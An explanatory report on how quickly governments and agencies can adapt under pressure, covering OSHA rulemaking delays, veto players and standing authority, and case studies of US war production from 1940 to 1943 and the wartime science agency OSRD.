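# Precedents for rapid institutional adaptation under time pressure

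## What fast action by institutions means and how to measure it

Governments, central banks and public agencies usually take years to change a rule or begin a new activity. A few times in the past century, they have done so in months or days. The United States turned its factories to war production from 1940 and set up a new agency for wartime science. In 2008, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, improvised a rescue of the financial system. During the COVID-19 pandemic, central banks intervened again in March 2020, the US government ran the vaccine programme Operation Warp Speed, and regulators authorized vaccines and tests for emergency use. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used an export-control power on two AI models. Whether any of these cases can serve as a precedent depends on what made it fast, what was spent or sacrificed for that speed, and whether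 the same conditions hold elsewhere.

It is easy to underestimate how long institutions ordinarily take to act. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, measured this for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace hazards. GAO's report *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) covers the 58 significant standards OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010. OSHA took an average of 7 years and 9 months to get from its first public notice to a final rule. The quickest standard took 15 months, and the slowest, on scaffolds, took 19 years.

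Institutional adaptation means a change in what an organisation does, in its legal powers or in the rules it works under. For example, a central bank adapts when it starts lending to a kind of firm it has never lent to before. Announcing a task force is not yet adaptation. A believable promise can steady a market or a supplier before any official does anything more, but announcements are easy to make and come early, so dating a response from its announcement makes almost any government look quick. Even a concrete step may change less than it seems to. Econlib's *What do you mean by policy lags* separates the day a central bank takes concrete steps from the day its policy actually becomes tighter or looser, and allows that years may pass between them. If a bank begins to raise interest rates from a level far too low, its policy may still be loose.

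### The four dates

Economists have long divided delay into parts. *Fiscal-Monetary Activism* (1972) quotes Milton Friedman on three lags, of which one runs from the need for action to the moment when somebody recognises the need. Textbooks now speak of recognition, implementation and impact lags. For the history of an institution it is more useful to fix four dates:

- the first credible warning, when someone with evidence puts the problem before the institution
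- the decision to act, when a person with the authority to commit the institution does so
- the first operation, such as the first loan or the first delivery
- the full effect, when the response reaches the scale that its planners intended

Speed is the time between two dates, such as those of the warning, the decision or the start of work, and a claim about speed means very little without both dates. Suppose that chemists warn two water agencies on the same day that a pipe lining releases poison. Agency A argues for two years before deciding to replace the pipes, then has a crew working ten days later. Agency B decides within a month but has no spare pipe or crews and needs eight months to find them.

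| Gap | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Warning to decision | 24 months | 1 month |
| Decision to first operation | 10 days | 8 months |
| First operation to full effect | 36 months | 18 months |
| Warning to full effect | about 60 months | 27 months |

For the people who drank the water, the bottom row mattered more than the ten days Agency A will be remembered for. In that row, Agency B took less than half as long as Agency A. The economists Cagan and Schwartz make the same point about monetary policy, that a central bank can change the money supply quickly but a long delay before the change affects the economy can cancel that advantage.

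OSHA published its final ergonomics rule, meant to prevent muscle and joint injuries, one year after proposing it, which is very fast by the agency's standards. However, OSHA had first taken up the subject more than eight years before the final rule. The rule never took full effect because Congress struck it down.

The date of the warning is the hardest to determine. Lumen Learning's *Practical Problems with Discretionary Fiscal & Monetary Policy* notes that economic statistics often take months to show a downturn, and a few months more to show that it is a recession rather than a blip. Officials also receive many warnings, most of which come to nothing, so it is unfair to measure from one chosen in hindsight. The warning must have been credible on the evidence available at the time. GAO avoided this problem by measuring from OSHA's first public notice to the publication of the final rule.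 Its average therefore leaves out both the time before OSHA took up a hazard and the time employers needed to comply.

### Why institutions are normally slow

One reason is the number of people or bodies whose agreement a change requires, which Tsebelis (2000) calls "veto players" in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*. A new law in Greece needs the agreement of parliament, while one in the United States needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president, unless two thirds of each house override his veto.

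Tsebelis's geometry explains why extra veto players slow change even when all of them are reasonable. Each player has a favourite point on a map of possible policies and prefers policies nearer to it. The player will accept anything inside a circle that is centred on that point and passes through the present policy. A change has to satisfy every player, so it must lie where all the circles overlap. Each further player adds a circle, which may shrink the overlap or leave it unchanged but cannot enlarge it. The overlap stays the same when the new player's favourite point lies among those of the existing players, because any change they all accept will also suit the new player. The distance between players therefore matters as well as their number. The geometry also suggests why a focusing event, a sudden and visible harm, might hasten agreement. If the present policy becomes worse for every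 player, all the circles widen.

Institutions can remove a veto by changing the procedure they use. When President Mitterrand of France refused to sign the ordinances of a right-wing majority, the majority brought the same texts to parliament as ordinary laws, which did not need his signature. The Single European Act of 1987 let Europe's governments decide by qualified majority where they had previously required unanimity. They then passed hundreds of pieces of legislation and completed the single market within five years. The voting rule does not fully explain this speed, because by then the governments had also agreed that they wanted a single market.

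Vetoes primarily protect whoever does well under the present policy. Tsebelis declines to call stability good or bad because an observer's view of it depends on whether he likes the status quo. But vetoes also have a more general benefit, since people who invest or sign contracts want some assurance that the rules will last. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* describes a common view in the literature that a state's capacity to change its policies conflicts with its capacity to sustain them. In *Federalist No. 70*, Hamilton wanted a single executive for energy and a numerous legislature for deliberation.

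Consultation takes time. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) explains that a US agency must normally publish a proposed rule, let the public comment, and respond to the significant comments when it issues the final version. OSHA must also study whether each affected industry can meet the standard and afford it, and it relies on employers to let its staff in to look. If it wants to survey an industry, designing the survey and getting approval take at least a year. Officials told GAO that the small-business panels required for some rules add about eight months. These steps give the people who will bear a rule a chance to be heard before it binds them, and give the agency facts it could hardly get otherwise.

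Courts review most federal rules only for whether they are "arbitrary" or "capricious", but they require OSHA to support its standards with substantial evidence. In 1980 the Supreme Court threw out OSHA's limit on benzene because the agency had not determined that existing exposure posed a significant risk, and OSHA has since generally done a numerical risk assessment for each health standard. This kind of review guards against officials who act on a hunch or a grudge. Several experts told GAO that it also leads OSHA to try to make every standard lawsuit-proof, but OSHA officials denied going that far.

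Procurement rules and budgets slow government purchasing. An agency that wants to make a large purchase must usually describe what it wants to buy, invite competing bids and give the losing bidders a way to object. These rules protect public money from favouritism and inflated prices. Legislatures vote money in advance for stated purposes, which keeps control of taxing and spending with elected members. An agency that discovers a new need mid-year may therefore have no money to meet it, even if it has the will and the legal power to do so.

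Some delay serves no protective purpose. The political appointees who run OSHA typically stay about three years, so the average standard takes longer than two appointees' tenures, and new appointees tend to bring new priorities. The ergonomics rule moved fast at the end because OSHA assigned nearly 50 full-time standards staff to it, compared with a typical total of five people, while other standards waited. Deadlines seem to help. Nine of the 58 standards had time limits set by Congress or a court, and OSHA finished them in 55 months on average, about half the time it took for the others. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of deadlines, because Congress had also waived some of the usual steps for at least three of the nine.

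The growth of procedure doesn't fully explain the delays either. Officials and experts blamed the requirements that Congress and presidents have added since 1980, but the average time for a standard fell from 118 months in the 1990s to 91 months in the following decade.

*Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) treats speed as a paramount objective in crises and argues that it may call for different tools from those of ordinary innovation policy. Any of the protections might then be given up for speed. OSHA's fastest standard of the whole period, which took 15 months, set or updated exposure limits for more than 400 air contaminants in a single rule. A federal appeals court struck it down in 1992 because OSHA had not made the case for each substance. GAO marks two of the 58 standards as wholly void, this one and the ergonomics standard, which Congress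 killed. Two rules prove little, and Congress may have had its own reasons, but neither rule should be counted as a success of speed.

### Standing authority, new law, money and independence

An official who wants to act quickly will look first for standing authority, a legal power he can use without a new law. New legislation needs the approval of every veto player. Standing authority got that approval when it was first enacted, perhaps decades ago, so now only the official named in the statute has to decide to use it. The drawback is that the legislators who approved the power were not voting on its present use.

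In the most common American example of fast action, a modest one, an agency issues a rule without first proposing it and inviting comment. Agencies may do this when they find "good cause" to believe the ordinary steps would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* cites a Government Accountability Office (GAO) finding that agencies issued about 35 percent of major rules without a proposal between 2003 and 2010, for this or other reasons. A later GAO review covered major interim final rules, which take effect before the public comments, and found that agencies cited good cause for about 71 percent of those issued from January 2013 to January 2025. Agencies normally propose major rules first, but skipping that step is not always extraordinary.

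Rules issued quickly under the good cause exception, without prior public comment, may not last. Coghlan (2025), in an updated edition of *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking*, notes that courts sometimes reject an agency's claim of good cause and may then nullify the rule. They are less likely to nullify it if the agency takes comments after publication and issues a new final rule to replace the hurried one.

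A legal power to act immediately can be nearly useless in practice. The law that created OSHA lets it issue an emergency temporary standard, effective on the day of publication, if workers face "grave danger" and the standard is necessary to protect them. OSHA issued nine of these standards between 1971 and 1983, and courts stayed or struck down five, at least in part. In 1983 it used the power to lower the limit for asbestos, estimating that six months of the lower limit would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths. The court found the estimate too uncertain and thought the public should be able to comment on that sort of analysis. OSHA had issued no further emergency standard when GAO reported in 2012. This is partly because the law gives OSHA six months to replace an emergency standard with a permanent one, which requires the same evidence that ordinarily takes years to gather.

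An institution needs both legal authority to act and an appropriation, which is money that a legislature has voted for a stated purpose. An official may have the legal power to buy something but no appropriation to pay for it. Legislatures also sometimes vote funds for a task that no agency yet has the power to carry out.

Agency independence means that the head of government cannot dismiss an agency's leaders merely because he disagrees with them. In the United States, statutes have usually protected this independence by letting the president remove board members only for cause, such as neglect of duty. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court held this protection unconstitutional for the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates business. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president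 can now probably dismiss the members of dozens of similar agencies at will. The Federal Reserve is an exception, at least for now. On the same day, the Court ruled for Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom the president had tried to dismiss. The Congressional Research Service describes that ruling as upholding the governors' protection, but Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026) describes a narrower 5–4 ruling that keeps Cook in office while her lawsuit continues.

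Independence is meant to let officials make decisions that would lose an elected leader votes. It could speed up action, because an independent board can act without the president's consent, or slow it down, because the board's members have to agree with one another. Hamilton thought that "decision, activity, secrecy, and despatch" come more readily from one person than from several. Congress could respond to the Slaughter ruling by requiring a quorum or a supermajority before such boards act, but the Congressional Research Service warns that such rules might leave an agency unable to act quickly, or at all.

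### The problem of selection

The cases that people remember as fast are mostly successes. Even if every famous rapid response began under a standing legal power, that would not show that standing powers produce speed, because slow and failed responses may have begun under them too. Geddes (1990) makes this point about economic growth in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*. A researcher who studies only the two fastest-growing countries can find out what they have in common, but also needs to know whether the slow-growing countries lack it.

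Geddes tested the point on the argument that repressing labour helps growth, which several scholars had drawn from the weak unions in fast-growing economies such as Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil. Geddes scored developing countries from 1, for free unions and legal strikes, to 4, for unions that were illegal or wholly under government control, and compared the scores with growth in income per head between 1960 and 1982. The repression score accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth among East Asian countries but only 7 percent across the developing world, where more repression went with slightly slower growth. Geddes did not claim to have refuted the argument, since a test with two variables cannot do that, but the pattern that had made it persuasive did not appear in the larger group of countries.

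The East Asian countries were chosen for their region rather than their growth, but the result was still misleading because the region happened to grow fast. Cases drawn only from wars, crashes and epidemics could mislead in the same way if institutions tend to hurry in emergencies. *Insights and Pitfalls* observes that disputes about selection bias often get stuck because the parties disagree over how to define the outcome and what to compare it with. Avoiding that here means choosing the two dates before deciding which responses were fast. Selection can also leave out slow cases. GAO's average covers only the standards that OSHA finished, so it omits the silica standard, which OSHA staff had been working on since 1997 and were still working on in 2012.

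The remedy is to compare the celebrated responses with slow and mistaken ones, and to look for delays within the celebrated ones. The cases that follow include both. OSHA's emergency power shows how much we can learn from including a failure. The Mine Safety and Health Administration, which does for mines what OSHA does for other workplaces, has a power with almost the same wording. It issued five emergency standards between 1987 and GAO's report in 2012, and nobody challenged any of them in court. Someone who studied only the mine agency would credit this record to its standing authority. Comparing it with OSHA reveals other possible explanations. The mine agency deals with one industry, must inspect every mine at least twice a year, and defends its rules under an easier legal test.

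## The conversion of American industry to war production, 1940 to 1943

The United States had hardly any arms industry when Germany invaded Poland in September 1939. Its army had fewer than 200,000 men, and troops on manoeuvres carried broomsticks instead of rifles. In 1943 American factories made 29,500 tanks, more than Germany made in the whole war. *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (Gropman, 1996) puts the peak of American munitions output in late 1943 and early 1944. That was about three and a half years after the fall of France in June 1940, but less than two years after the last civilian car left the production line in February 1942. Counting from the second date makes the mobilization look much faster, but it leaves out twenty months in which the country built factories, argued over priorities and went on making cars.

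### From foreign orders to the last civilian car

Britain and France placed large munitions orders with American companies in 1939 and 1940, before the United States was arming itself on any scale. Gropman credits these orders with helping to lay the foundation for the aircraft industry's growth, but the head start was limited. In 1940 Douglas was making seven variations of one aircraft for seven customers, which was far from mass production. American industry had also filled large Allied orders before the country entered the First World War, yet American troops fought that war largely with French and British weapons. To avoid a repeat, War Department planners spent the years between the wars writing mobilization plans built around one powerful agency, but President Roosevelt did not create anything like it until 1943.

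When Germany attacked France and the Low Countries in May 1940, Roosevelt revived the National Defense Advisory Commission under a 1916 statute that was still in force, so he didn't need a vote in Congress. The commission's seven members had no chairman and no power to make decisions. Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft a year, but nobody told the commission what kinds to build. In January 1941 he added the Office of Production Management under William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors, and Sidney Hillman, a labour leader. It too could only advise him on industrial priorities. In August he set up a board to allocate materials under Donald Nelson, an executive from the retailer Sears, who became both Knudsen's subordinate and, on allocation, his superior. Gropman blames much of this confusion on Roosevelt's liking for rival agencies. He also cites the historian Robert Cuff, who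 thought American politics had left the president little room to do better.

War production was funded faster than it was organised. In the second half of 1940, Congress appropriated $10.5 billion for munitions contracts, nine times what the army and navy together had spent in fiscal 1937.

In the first half of 1941 Knudsen announced that every carmaker had agreed to cut its 1942 output by a fifth. Time magazine called this and General Motors' decision to skip new models for 1943 the biggest news since the defence programme began. The cut was expected to free some 70,000 skilled workers and 1.38 million tons of steel. But the companies were cutting from 5.2 million vehicles, close to a record, and the industry had exceeded the new quota of about 4.16 million in only six years of its history. The cut also did little harm to profits, because a company paying the excess-profits tax owed 62 cents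 less in tax for each dollar of profit it lost. When Leon Henderson, who was in charge of prices and civilian supply, ordered deeper cuts in July, the Office of Production Management disputed his right to do so. Roosevelt gave that office the power in August. Nelson's board then began planning further cuts in car production, and in October it told manufacturers to stop using copper in almost all civilian goods.

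The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 ended the argument. On 16 January 1942 Roosevelt created the War Production Board, which could compel any producer to accept war orders, and made Nelson its chairman. One of Nelson's first orders stopped civilian car production. According to a Seton Hall University digest of that month's newspapers, officials postponed the ban from 15 January to 2 February after car dealers protested to a House committee, and let manufacturers who had not filled their quotas ask for more time. The last car came off the line on 10 February.

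Nelson left weapons purchasing to the army and navy, and other agencies continued to contest his decisions. Only the president could settle these disputes until 27 May 1943, when he put James Byrnes, a former Supreme Court justice, at the head of a new Office of War Mobilization and backed his rulings. Byrnes started with a staff of ten, while the War Production Board grew to about 20,000. Production peaked six months after his appointment, so most of the expansion had happened under the earlier, widely criticized arrangements.

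### How a car plant changed over

A car factory contains machine tools, such as lathes and presses, that cut or shape metal. Each needs equipment made for a particular part, such as a die that shapes a stamped sheet or a fixture that holds a casting still while the machine cuts it. To convert the factory, engineers first needed drawings of the weapon. They divided it into parts and decided which existing machines could make each one. A general-purpose lathe might stay in place with a new fixture, while a machine built to make one car part might have to be removed. Chrysler, the country's first big tank manufacturer, received its first tank blueprints and its first order about nine months after the invasion of Poland.

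Toolmakers, who were scarce, then had to make the new dies and fixtures. Clark (1942) reported in *The Strange Story of the Reuther Plan* that the change to new 1942 car models would occupy 12,000 to 15,000 skilled mechanics. General Motors' decision about its 1943 models was therefore important, and *Time* estimated that it would release 15 million man-hours of work. Factories also had to order machine tools they lacked. Gropman finds that no shortage delayed defence production more in early 1941. Machine tool makers eventually raised their output more than sixfold.

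Car assembly lines could not fit bombers, so companies also built new plants, and this was most of what they did in 1941. Ford built an aircraft engine plant beside its River Rouge works and a bomber plant at Willow Run, outside Detroit, and Chrysler built a tank arsenal for the government. Clark found that among the three largest carmakers, only General Motors did much conversion before Pearl Harbor, and only in a small portion of its plant. Wholesale conversion came after civilian car production was halted. During the war the car industry made 80 percent of the country's tanks and tank parts and more than half of its aircraft engines. Smaller manufacturers also converted. International Silver, for example, switched from tableware to surgical instruments, automatic rifles and gasoline bombs.

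*The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces, explains that aircraft companies had trouble finding subcontractors to make parts in 1940 and 1941 because many suitable firms valued their ties to carmakers and preferred civilian work. Once the government cut car production, those firms had to look for war work. Subcontractors made about 30 percent of wartime airframes (aircraft without their engines and equipment) by weight.

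The last step was retraining. Before the war, highly skilled mechanics had assembled each aircraft from the floor up, adjusting the parts as they went. On an assembly line, managers could divide the same work into small tasks that newcomers learned quickly. Output per airframe worker rose from 1.05 pounds a day in July 1941 to 2.70 pounds three years later. Finding people to run the factories was harder. The five leading airframe companies averaged 3,500 employees each at the end of 1938 and more than 100,000 five years later. According to one study quoted in the official history, the time needed to build up their managements was a principal limit on the speed of expansion.

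Mass production also needs a fixed design, but combat units kept asking for more armour, guns or fuel. The Army Air Forces let factories keep building a standard model and sent the finished aircraft to modification centres, which employed more than 45,000 people at their peak. Many aircraft were therefore counted as produced before they were ready for combat.

### Willow Run

Ford's production chief, Charles Sorensen, promised that Willow Run would produce a B-24 heavy bomber every hour. The plant was under construction in 1941. Most aircraft makers moved towards assembly lines in stages, but Ford set up a complete one from the start. *The Production Record* notes that Ford still began production later than most other airframe manufacturers and needed more help from the aircraft industry than it had first sought.

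*Willow Run Bomber Plant*, an admiring account by The Henry Ford, a museum in Michigan, emphasises the government's constant design changes, each of which required slow and expensive alterations to the assembly line. As the problems continued into 1943, critics nicknamed the plant "Will it Run". Senator Harry Truman, whose committee was investigating waste in the war effort, visited in April 1942 and February 1943 and was not persuaded by the company's explanation.

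He had some reason to doubt it, since other manufacturers also received design changes and most of them were producing sooner. In January 1943 Consolidated's San Diego plant needed 24,800 man-hours to build each bomber of the same type, and a year later it needed 14,500. But each change disrupted Ford's production more because its method depended on a fixed design. Ford had accepted a slow start in exchange for a very high production rate later, whether or not its managers saw it that way at the time.

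Willow Run reached its high rate in April 1944, when it worked two nine-hour shifts six days a week and produced 453 bombers in 468 working hours, or one every 62 minutes. Ford was planning to reach 650 aircraft a month in the autumn of 1944 when the government sharply cut its order, because it now wanted the more advanced B-29 for the war against Japan. By June 1945 Willow Run had built 6,792 complete aircraft and 1,893 kits for other factories to assemble, but very few of them in 1942, when the Allies were shortest of aircraft.

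### The dispute over 1941

Walter Reuther, a toolmaker who had become a leader of the United Automobile Workers, thought the car industry could have started converting much earlier. In December 1940 his union sent Roosevelt a plan to build 500 aircraft a day with the industry's idle capacity. Reuther proposed to fit existing machines with new dies and fixtures, and to skip the 1942 car models so that toolmakers would be free to make this equipment. The companies would pool their machines and workers, and a joint board of labour, management and government would run the programme. Union members had surveyed idle machines across the industry, whereas each company knew only its own plants. Reuther believed the first aircraft could fly within six months.

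Knudsen replied that only a very small part of the existing plant could make aircraft engine parts. His objection had technical merit, because engine parts had to fit far more exactly than car parts and Detroit lacked some of the necessary machine tools. Ford also had difficulty with its first test runs when it began making Pratt & Whitney engines under licence in 1941. The president of the aircraft makers' trade association made a weaker objection, taking the labour and floor space needed to build one aircraft by hand and multiplying by 500 a day, without allowing for the savings from mass production.

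Clark believed the companies' real objections were that pooling would have required Chrysler to hand engineering secrets to Ford in peacetime, and that managers saw the joint board as a way for the union to take over the factories. Reuther and Knudsen met on 1 March 1941 and agreed that Reuther would study the drawings of an aircraft engine. They later disagreed about who was supposed to provide the drawings, and ten months after the meeting Reuther said he was still waiting for them.

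Reuther's target was far too high. Five hundred aircraft a day is more than 180,000 a year, and the whole country built about 96,000 in 1944, its best year. Ford's troubles at Willow Run also suggest that his six-month schedule was unachievable. But the industry also abandoned its own estimate. In December 1940 it had insisted that only 10 to 15 percent of its facilities could serve defence production. The following October the automotive engineer Alex Taub testified that it now freely admitted that 50 percent could, and possibly 70 percent in some areas.

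Clark considered both sides' percentages nearly meaningless because nobody had said what the factories were supposed to make. If the army had wanted millions of trucks, almost all the machinery could have been used, but converting it to make machine guns would have been much harder. The army and navy had not ordered enough of anything to require wholesale conversion, and the public was still buying cars. The jobs of Reuther's own members were also at stake. When Henderson ordered car output halved, the union expected 100,000 to 150,000 layoffs and was as upset as the managers. The companies had little financial reason to hurry, since three of the largest earned about $430 million in the first nine months of 1941, more than in all of 1940.

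The proposal to skip the 1942 models was probably the most practical part of the plan. It would have put toolmakers to work on weapons months earlier, if the army could tell them which weapons it wanted.

### Paying for the factories

Manufacturers feared that if they built munitions plants and war never came, they would be left with useless buildings. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, concluded that a capitalist country preparing for war had to let business profit from it. The government reduced manufacturers' risk in several ways.

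One was a faster tax write-off. A company normally deducts the cost of a factory from its taxable income over the factory's life. A change that the Senate Finance Committee passed by 11 votes to 10 in July 1940 let it deduct the cost of a munitions plant over five years. For a $10 million plant that would ordinarily last twenty years, the yearly deduction would rise from $500,000 to $2 million. At the 62 percent marginal rate that Time calculated for large carmakers, this would cut the company's tax by $1.24 million a year instead of $310,000. After five years the company would have recovered $6.2 million and would still own the plant.

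For companies unwilling to invest even on those terms, the government put up the money. In June 1940 Congress authorized the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender, to finance building and equipping plants. Its subsidiary, the Defense Plant Corporation, paid for factories, owned them and leased them to manufacturers to run. If a factory became worthless when the war ended, the public bore the loss. After Pearl Harbor the government financed most factory construction, including 97 percent of construction in the synthetic rubber industry. The country spent about $2 billion on factories in 1940, more than $4 billion in 1941 and almost $8.5 billion in 1942. About two fifths of that total was therefore spent before civilian car production stopped.

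In March 1942 Nelson ordered officials to negotiate contracts instead of inviting competing bids, which saved a great deal of time. Most were cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts, in which the government repaid the manufacturer's costs and added an agreed fee, so a manufacturer could start work on a weapon before anyone knew what it would cost. The law capped the fee at 7 percent, and the usual fee was 5 percent. Gropman objects that such contracts did not encourage companies to control their costs. Overspending did not raise a company's fee, but the company lost nothing by it because the government repaid its costs.

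### Rationing steel, copper and aluminium

Metal was too scarce for money alone to secure it, so officials at first gave urgent orders a priority rating, and suppliers had to fill the highest ratings first. Since every agency wanted its own orders at the front and nobody limited the number of top ratings, too many orders soon had an A-1. Officials created a higher rating, A-1-A, but too many orders got that as well. They then expanded the grades to run from A-1-A to A-1-J and later added an AA band above them all, and the system broke down. A rating set an order's place in the queue but did not guarantee that any metal would be left when its turn came. Bad forecasts made the problem worse. The army and navy's joint munitions board had estimated that a four-million-man army would need 25,000 tons of copper in the first two years of war, but the true figure was nearly a million tons.

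The War Production Board announced a replacement, the Controlled Materials Plan, in November 1942. It worked in quarterly rounds:

1. Each subcontractor listed the steel, copper and aluminium needed for one unit of its product and sent the list to the company it supplied.
2. The main contractor added its own needs and passed the total to the agency buying the weapon, such as the War Department or the Maritime Commission.
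3. The agency submitted the requirements of all its programmes to the War Production Board, which compared the agencies' requests with the expected supply and gave each a share.
4. The agency divided its share among its main contractors, which kept what they needed and passed the rest down to their subcontractors.

Suppose the army wants 1,000 tanks in a quarter and each takes 20 tons of steel. If the army's share leaves only 15,000 tons for tanks, it can build 750 or divert steel from truck production. Under the priority system, it could have ordered all 1,000 and discovered the shortage when the factories ran out of steel. The plan forced the agencies to choose in advance, and it reduced the whole arms programme to what the metal supply could support.

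Gropman judges that the plan worked well, though running it took thousands of people and much time. The board phased it in from the second quarter of 1943 and had it fully working in the third, only a few months before munitions output peaked. The plan may have raised and steadied that peak, but it came too late to explain the growth of 1942.

### Miracle or myth

Admiring accounts of the mobilization rest on stories like Willow Run's. The museum says the plant embodied the "Arsenal of Democracy", Roosevelt's phrase for an America that would arm the Allies. Gropman wrote his history partly to counter such nostalgia, which he thought would leave the country unprepared for another mobilization. He points out that industrial output grew less between 1941 and 1945 (25 percent) than in the peacetime years from 1921 to 1925 (53 percent).

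That comparison depends heavily on its dates. Industry was already busy in 1941, whereas 1921 was a slump year, and by 1945 war production was falling. When Gropman ends both periods a year earlier, wartime growth is larger, at 45 percent against 38. Total output also doesn't reflect the most important change, from making cars and refrigerators to making weapons. Gropman reprints estimates by the economic historian Mark Harrison that show this better, giving the value of each country's combat munitions in billions of dollars at 1944 American prices.

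| Country | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.5 | 4.5 | 20 | 38 | 42 |
| Britain | 3.5 | 6.5 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Soviet Union | 5 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 14 | 16 |
| Germany | 6 | 6 | 8.5 | 13.5 | 17 |

American war output grew 28-fold in four years, in large part because it started so low. But the increase in 1942 alone was $15.5 billion, more than the Soviet Union's entire war output that year. Since a large factory takes a year or more to build and equip, much of this increase probably came from plants begun in 1940 and 1941 rather than from car factories converted in the spring of 1942.

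Gropman accepts that the speed was more impressive than the totals, but argues that the United States should have done better given its abundant raw materials, about eight million unemployed people in 1940, and two oceans between its factories and enemy bombers. In 1943 about 35 percent of its working population was in the forces or war industry, compared with 45 percent in Britain and 54 percent in the Soviet Union. He thinks better organisation could have produced more weapons sooner and perhaps shortened the war. Nobody can test that, but the years of powerless agencies make it plausible.

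### Costs

The rush to convert industry caused some waste. The War Department ordered plants it did not need while materials and construction workers were scarce. The historian Alan Milward, whom Gropman cites, found that the government had helped build new factories that had no chance of getting the raw materials for their planned production. Officials converted locomotive works to make tanks when the Allies needed locomotives more, and switched truck plants to aircraft, which led to a shortage of trucks.

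Rubber was the worst of the shortages that money could not quickly fix. When the United States entered the war, it had 540,000 tons in stock, roughly one year's civilian use, and Japan soon cut off most of the supply. Imports fell from about 208,000 tons in the first quarter of 1942 to 11,000 in the third. The government built a synthetic rubber industry almost from nothing, but its plants did not make 100,000 tons in a quarter until the end of 1943. In the meantime, officials rationed gasoline, mainly to save tyres.

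About 100 large companies received the great majority of war contracts, in a country with 184,000 manufacturing firms. In February and May 1942 Nelson stopped the production of more than 400 civilian goods containing iron or steel, and many small firms that could neither convert nor obtain materials went bankrupt. He argued that he had neither the time nor the staff to deal with every manufacturer. Corporate profits after tax more than doubled in real terms, while labour gained 21 percent.

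American civilians could not buy new cars and had trouble getting refrigerators and tyres, but total personal consumption at its wartime low, in 1942, was still 5 percent higher than in 1940. In Britain, consumption fell to 70 percent of its prewar level. The United States could make many more weapons without making civilians poorer on average because it had idle workers and machines to put to use.

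## The wartime science agency

In June 1940, eighteen months before the United States entered the war, Roosevelt created the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) to pay universities and firms for weapons research. He gave its scientists both money and the authority to spend it, whereas the industrial commission he had revived in May had no power to make decisions. In 1941 he put the NDRC inside a larger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which also covered medical research. OSRD spent about $536 million, or more than $9 billion in 2022 prices. It ran the government's research on atomic fission until May 1943, when it handed that work to the Army's Manhattan Project.

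### Ten minutes with the president

Vannevar Bush, an electrical engineer, was president of the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private research body. Soon after Germany invaded Poland in September 1939, he became convinced that war would reach the United States and that the government had to organise the country's scientists. His model was the federal committee for aircraft research, which he had chaired. The heads of MIT, Harvard and Bell Labs supported him.

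Bush sought a meeting with Roosevelt through Frederic Delano, a Carnegie trustee and the president's uncle, and first saw Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest adviser, according to Xconomy's *Milestones of Innovation 8* (2015). Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says he had also cleared the plan with the armed forces and the existing science agencies. On 12 June 1940 he showed Roosevelt the plan on a single page. OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, describes four short paragraphs and Carnegie Science describes six bullet points, but both say Roosevelt approved it in ten minutes. The formal order followed on 27 June, and the committee met on 2 July.

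Bush's ten-minute meeting with Roosevelt followed about nine months of thinking and lobbying, and took place as France was falling. Roosevelt needed no new law because he paid for the committee from his discretionary budget. Bush later recalled complaints that a few scientists had made an "end run" around the established channels to get authority and money, which was a fair description of what happened.

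NDRC placed more than 200 contracts in its first year, but its job was limited to research and excluded the engineering needed to make a device usable. It also did no medical work, although disease had killed more American servicemen than wounds had in nearly every earlier war. Roosevelt created OSRD on 28 June under his existing powers, citing the national emergency he had declared a month earlier (*Executive Order 8807*, 1941). Bush became its director, and Congress began to fund it through ordinary appropriations. The budget grew from $6.2 million in NDRC's first year to $142.5 million in the third, under OSRD.

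### How OSRD commissioned research

*The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) is the fullest modern account of the agency's methods. Bush used his direct access to the president sparingly, but other agencies knew he had it. When the Naval Research Laboratory treated NDRC as a competitor, he won the support of other Navy offices instead.

Ideas for weapons research came from OSRD's own scientists, the armed services and Allied governments. A specialist section turned each idea into a proposal with a likely contractor, a cost and a duration. The committee voted weekly and Bush made the final decision, on the spot if the matter was urgent. His first condition was that a project help win the war, so most of the money went to applied research. Medical proposals came from individual laboratories, and panels of outside researchers graded them, which was a new practice.

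Before the war the federal government paid for very little outside research except in agriculture, and many academics feared that public money would bring public control. At its first meeting NDRC decided to contract out its research instead of doing it in its own laboratories. That summer it surveyed universities' staff and equipment, and then favoured contractors that needed to add the least of either. A contract stated the problem in general terms, left the method to the researcher, and required a final report by a fixed date. It might run for only six months, with an informal understanding that good progress would bring an extension. The committee could review a project within a week, and contractors almost always started work under a letter of intent, weeks or months before signing the contract.

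OSRD also had to offer terms that contractors would accept. It reimbursed overhead, the general costs of running an institution, at 50 percent for universities and 100 percent for firms. Patents caused more trouble. NDRC's original clause, later called the short form, let the government decide whether to patent an invention and who would own it. Several companies refused to sign because they had spent years and their own money building expertise, and they feared that the government might license an invention to their competitors but not to them.

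After long negotiations, NDRC offered a second clause, the long form, which gave the contractor the first right to patent and gave the government a permanent free licence for military purposes. NDRC had wanted the licence to cover all government use but could not get this. It kept the short form for medicine and for large university programmes such as radar, where the government supplied much of the equipment and staff.

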